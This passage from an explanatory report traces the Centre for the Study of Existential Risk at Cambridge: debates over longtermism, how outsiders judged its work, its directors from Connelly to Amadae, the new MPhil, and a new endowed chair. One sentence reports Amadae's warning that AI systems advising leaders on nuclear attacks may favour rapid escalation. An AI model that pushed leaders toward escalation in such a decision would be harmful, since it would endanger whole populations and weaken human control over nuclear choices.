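To show that transhumanists are unusual people, they used a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of them men. That survey is weak evidence about researchers in 2021. They conceded that an unpopular moral view may still be correct, and that many authors accept only parts of the approach. The point about the definition is stronger, because it does not depend on how many people hold each view.

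The book version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argued that academics' philosophy matters even though they do not make the decisions, because the field was deliberately seeking influence over the people who do. One of its examples was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which Whittlestone had joined.

Another reply is that people can worry about extinction for quite different reasons. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek had already argued that extinction would wrong earlier generations, who made sacrifices for posterity. Cremer and Kemp accepted that other moral theories give reasons to care about extinction, but denied that those theories had yet produced a good case for strong longtermism.

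Kemp was not writing for the centre, and not all his colleagues shared his view. When Avin and colleagues submitted evidence to the House of Lords on CSER's behalf, they used Bostrom's definition almost word for word. But they also asked the committee to consider inequality, differences in power, and whether policies would have real public support, which is close to what Cremer and Kemp wanted. The disagreement was mostly about moral foundations, and it did not stop people working together. Kemp wrote about AI governance with Maas, who was happy to describe his own work as longtermist.

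### What outsiders made of it

When Maas published his talk on an effective altruism forum, Nuño, a reader outside the centre, replied that parts of CSER seemed fairly valuable and others "essentially dead weight". He guessed that the best work was worth at least a hundred times as much as the worst, and asked whether donors could fund only some of it.

This was only an impression. Maas had covered less than half of the centre's recent work and had spent most of his time on AI, which he knew best. He answered that he had no settled ranking, and that some projects might look better simply because he could explain them better. The centre's breadth seemed wasteful to one reader, but another, who worked with ALLFED, an organisation concerned with feeding people after a catastrophe, was glad to see it moving into food shocks and volcanoes.

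The centre's own measures don't settle the question either. Its staff published twelve papers between May and September 2021, four of them in *Nature* group journals, but the number of papers doesn't measure whether they made a catastrophe less likely. Maas pointed to mentions of existential risk in British strategy documents and to frequent meetings with officials. He admitted it was difficult to trace any policy to one group's advice, and shared the credit with FHI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

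Maas told Nuño that donors could choose what their money funded. Large funders often paid for one theme and wanted to be sure that their grant was spent only on that. This limited what Rhodes or Ó hÉigeartaigh could do about any weak projects, since closing one would not necessarily have freed its money for a better one.

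## Why has the directorship changed hands since 2023, and what does the centre do now?

Most of CSER's funders paid for research on a theme, but the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns and makes grants on the risks of powerful technologies, helped to pay for a director. In *University of Cambridge* (2023), a summary of a $1 million grant to the centre, the institute reported that its support over the previous year had allowed CSER "to fund a full five-year position" for its next director. The centre could not have recruited one without that support.

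It is unclear whether the $1 million funded the post or added to earlier support. Spread over five years, it would be $200,000 a year, which could plausibly cover a professor's salary. The institute named no research topic for the director but expected the post to support the centre's work in general. As an example of that work, it cited the centre's 2022 record of 24 publications, a dozen academic visitors, and advice to governments and the UN Secretary-General.

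### A historian of secrecy and false alarms

Matthew Connelly came from Columbia University, where he was a professor of international and global history and had co-directed a social science research institute for seven years. From 2009 to 2013 he ran a programme there on the history and future of planetary threats, including nuclear war and pandemics. He then led History Lab, a project that uses data science to study what governments keep secret, especially about intelligence, surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. He had also worked with a team at the US Department of Homeland Security that forecast long-range threats to critical infrastructure.

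Two of his books bear on the centre's subject. In *The Declassification Engine*, published a few months before he started, he argued that the American secrecy system cannot be trusted to protect truly dangerous information. *Fatal Misconception* (2008) is a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion". CSER pointed out when it announced his appointment that experts were warning of famine when the book came out, and that fertility rates have fallen since. He had therefore studied what people do in the name of preventing a catastrophe, and how badly a confident forecast can turn out. He was also writing a history of how large institutions have predicted and prepared for the end of the world.

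Martin Rees welcomed Connelly as an eminent historian with long involvement in policy, and expected him to be "a major stimulus to CSER's wide-ranging work". Connelly was the first head of the centre to arrive as a full professor.

### July 2023 to January 2025

In 2023 the university placed CSER inside the new Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH), together with CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. Stephen Cave of CFI was ITH's director at its launch, according to CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*. CSER kept its name and its own director, but it now shared an institute with two centres that existed to study AI.

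The centre's research under Connelly remained as varied as before. Between May and November 2024, CSER posted twelve news items. They included a paper on Britain's preparedness for pandemics and its early response to Covid-19, a plan for research on "polycrisis" (several crises that make one another worse), and a piece on how people would react to a nuclear catastrophe. Kennedy Mbeva, a research associate, took part in an event on trade and development with Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the head of the World Trade Organization. In June the centre announced a book called *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, after its first Templeton project. None of the twelve headlines mentioned AI. They cover only the last part of Connelly's term and are a rough guide to the centre's research, but a centre that worked mainly on AI would be unlikely to produce that list.

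Connelly's term probably mattered more for what it started. In July 2024 CSER (2024) advertised for two assistant professors, at salaries from £45,585 to £57,696, to lead a new master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. Another version of the advertisement, the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk)*, called the degree the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. The centre planned to admit the first students in October 2025. Connelly and Rees also began talking to an American donor, Carl Feinberg, about how best to support the centre.

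Connelly left before either plan was realised. In November 2024 the University of Cambridge explained that he had been offered the post of vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia, where he would work on the ethical and effective use of AI in research and teaching. It gave no other reason. His directorship ended in January 2025, about eighteen months into a post funded for five years. He was to stay on CSER's advisory board. Columbia University's *Connelly, Matthew* now also lists him as a special adviser in the office of the university's president.

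### One year in the first instance

The university offered Connelly's successor much less, a one-year contract starting on 13 January 2025 or as soon as possible afterwards. The new director could work full or part time, or come on secondment from another employer. The university called the post interim, to allow time to make the case for a permanent one, "conditional on the success" of the new MPhil.

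It did not define success. Tying the post to the degree made some sense, since students pay fees every year and a university has reason to keep a centre that teaches them. But the timing was odd, because the first students were due nine months into a twelve-month contract, so the director would see only one term of teaching. CSER was also offering its new assistant professors four years of funding, so for a while the director would have a shorter contract than the junior staff.

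It is also unclear what happened to the rest of the Future of Life Institute's support. A five-year post that began in July 2023 would have lasted until mid-2028, so about three and a half years remained when Connelly left. The university's advertisement did not mention the institute. The institute may have agreed to fund Connelly specifically, or the centre may have kept the money and the university may not have wanted to promise a successor more than a year. Either explanation is consistent with the terms on offer.

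Applications closed on 25 November and interviews were due in early December, which left a successful candidate about five weeks to move. No new director had arrived by 13 January, and Amadae took up the post in March, up to two months after Connelly left. Jessica Bland, the deputy director, was the obvious person to run the centre in the meantime. She was already answering applicants' questions about the job and sat on the advisory board, but it isn't clear whether anyone formally appointed her acting director.

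### S. M. Amadae

Amadae was already a research affiliate of the centre in January 2025. She had also written a chapter with Shahar Avin, in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, about what happens when machine learning and autonomous systems are used to control nuclear weapons.

She is a political scientist with a tenured post at the University of Helsinki. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, she studies nuclear war, climate change as a collective action problem, and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. A collective action problem arises when everyone would gain if all of them acted, but each person does better by leaving it to the others. To address this problem in food shopping, her team in Finland designed a community cryptocurrency to record the wider benefits when shoppers chose sustainable products. The project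 was part of a €2.75 million European grant on which she was a co-investigator. She also helped lead a survey of Finnish opinion on defence as Finland joined NATO. Since 2021 she has directed an international master's programme at Helsinki, and that experience may have been as useful as her research because her job as director depended on a new degree.

A one-year contract from March 2025 would have run out in March 2026, but the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae* gave Amadae's title as director in June 2026. The university must therefore have extended or replaced the first contract. It is unclear whether the post is now permanent, or whether she came on secondment, which the advertisement allowed and which would suit somebody with tenure elsewhere. She probably still held the post in December 2026.

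Her most visible project so far is a free online course on nuclear weapons, which CSER announced on 16 February 2026. Amadae and her colleagues developed it with the University of Helsinki, basing it on a textbook that anyone can read free of charge, *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*. The course covers how the weapons shape alliances, whether attackers could reach warhead facilities through computer networks, and why the public should have a say in nuclear policy. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae said that a generation of researchers and arms control experts had died while the danger was growing again. She wanted to give citizens the knowledge to demand more openness from their governments.

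Amadae also told the university that a new arms race was starting, as the United States, Russia and China all rebuilt their weapons and command systems. She said Britain was in the "driver's seat" of proliferation in Europe because of its return to American-designed B61-12 gravity bombs, and suggested that this might break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That last claim is open to dispute, because the treaty recognises Britain as a nuclear-weapon state, so possessing such bombs is not a breach in itself. A case against Britain would have to rest on other provisions, such as the duty to pursue disarmament or the ban on passing weapons from one state to another.

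She warned that leaders might defer to an AI system because they have perhaps fifteen minutes to respond to an apparent attack, and that some systems tend to favour rapid escalation. In 2025 CSER advertised for a part-time research assistant to work with her on this subject and on nuclear security, initially for twelve months.

### Teaching posts

In January 2025 CSER listed eighteen full-time staff and had no assistant professors. Nine of the staff were research associates or senior research associates, the usual titles for researchers on grants. The others were the director and deputy director, an academic project manager, a temporary research assistant and five administrators. One of the five, Sophie Cray, was a postgraduate co-ordinator, although the students had not yet arrived. Another, Rachel Burgess, managed ITH, and Clare Arnstein divided her time between the institute and the centre.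 Few of the centre's early grants paid for administrators, so sharing them with two other centres was a practical benefit of joining ITH.

Both assistant professors already had ties to the centre. Charlotte Hammer, an epidemiologist who works on infectious disease and health security, had been a research affiliate. Alexandru Marcoci had been a senior research associate and remained an affiliate after leaving. He returned to study how AI affects social and democratic institutions. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced their appointments together with those of four new teachers at its other centres.

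Early in 2026 the University of Cambridge was recruiting for another post. *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience* listed ITH as the employer and placed the post at CSER, whereas in 2024 the centre had advertised in its own name. The post was funded for three years and combined research with helping in teaching, examining and admissions. The university was open to candidates who would bring a new subject to the centre, which suits a degree that needs teachers across the field.

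The change has not made the staff permanent, since the funding for these posts still runs out. The centre also still receives research grants. The Grantham Foundation is funding another post on environmental risk until September 2028, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*. In April, CSER (2026) also sought a researcher to work with Marcoci until July 2029 on Evidence Exchange, a programme that helps public and civil servants find and use academic research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, funds the programme. The researcher would concentrate on local and combined authorities. This work is far removed from the study of human extinction, but applicants still needed some enthusiasm for reducing global catastrophic risk.

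MPhil students learn what causes and worsens global risks, how to interpret research on events that have never happened, and how policymaking works in practice. The University of Cambridge also promises to teach "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices" in the field and to have students evaluate the field's ideas from different ethical points of view. Cremer and Kemp had wanted researchers to do more such evaluation.

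The university called the master's degree "popular" in its 2026 advertisement but did not give the number of students. In September 2026 it opened applications for the class of October 2027. It has also added a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, which is taking applications, and is looking for a third assistant professor. These steps suggest that the master's course is going well enough, since the university would be unlikely to expand in this way if it doubted the course.

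### The Feinberg chair

In 2025 Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune in software for financial markets and knew the centre through his friendship with Rees, gave it a multi-million-dollar endowment for a Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk. *An Investment in Civilization*, an account of the gift by Cambridge in America, the university's American fundraising arm, does not give the exact sum. Feinberg worries about pandemics, AI and nuclear war, and also about floods or solar flares that could knock out a region's electricity. He hoped the money would let CSER continue its work and perhaps widen it a little.

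The university invests the endowment and spends the returns, so the post need not end after three or five years, unlike those funded by the centre's other money. Rees called it "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". Amadae hoped it would persuade others to give on the same scale. The chair will not support a centre of eighteen people, but it could solve the problem of the directorship if the university gave both jobs to the same person. Cambridge in America did not name a holder or say whether the chair would go to the director.

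### Who has moved, and where AI research sits

Several people changed places between January 2025 and the middle of 2026.

| Person | Position in January 2025 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Connelly | Director, CSER | Vice dean for AI initiatives, Columbia |
| S. M. Amadae | Research affiliate | Director, CSER |
| Charlotte Hammer | Research affiliate | Assistant professor, CSER |
| Alexandru Marcoci | Research affiliate, former senior research associate | Assistant professor, CSER |
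| Shahar Avin | Senior research associate | Assistant research professor, CSER |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Director of AI:FAR, listed among CSER's alumni | Associate director, CFI |

Ó hÉigeartaigh's move is the most significant, because the centre had expected him to stay and work on AI after his interim term. By January 2025 the centre listed him among its 29 alumni, along with the AI researcher John Burden and the disarmament specialist Paul Ingram. It is unclear when Burden and Ingram left or where they went.

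A full comparison with 2026 is harder. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* list had 27 names in May 2026: twenty at CFI, five at the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, and only Amadae and Avin at CSER. But it omitted Hammer and Marcoci, even though Marcoci had been recruiting for the centre a month earlier, so it doesn't show that CSER had shrunk to two academics or that long-serving researchers such as Lalitha Sundaram and Lara Mani had left. It also listed Amadae as professor of international and global history, which is Connelly's title at Columbia and was probably left over from him.

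The list is better evidence of where the university now puts its AI researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh appears under CFI, as does Christoph Winter, an assistant professor of law and AI. CSER still does some AI research, mostly on how AI relates to other dangers or to institutions. Amadae works on AI and nuclear decisions, and Marcoci on AI and democracy. CSER's homepage in March 2026, as copied by the Longterm Wiki, showed four papers. One was about AI and the acquisition of biological weapons, another was about AI in higher education, and the other two were about people fleeing a volcanic eruption and the effects of warming beyond 1.5 °C.
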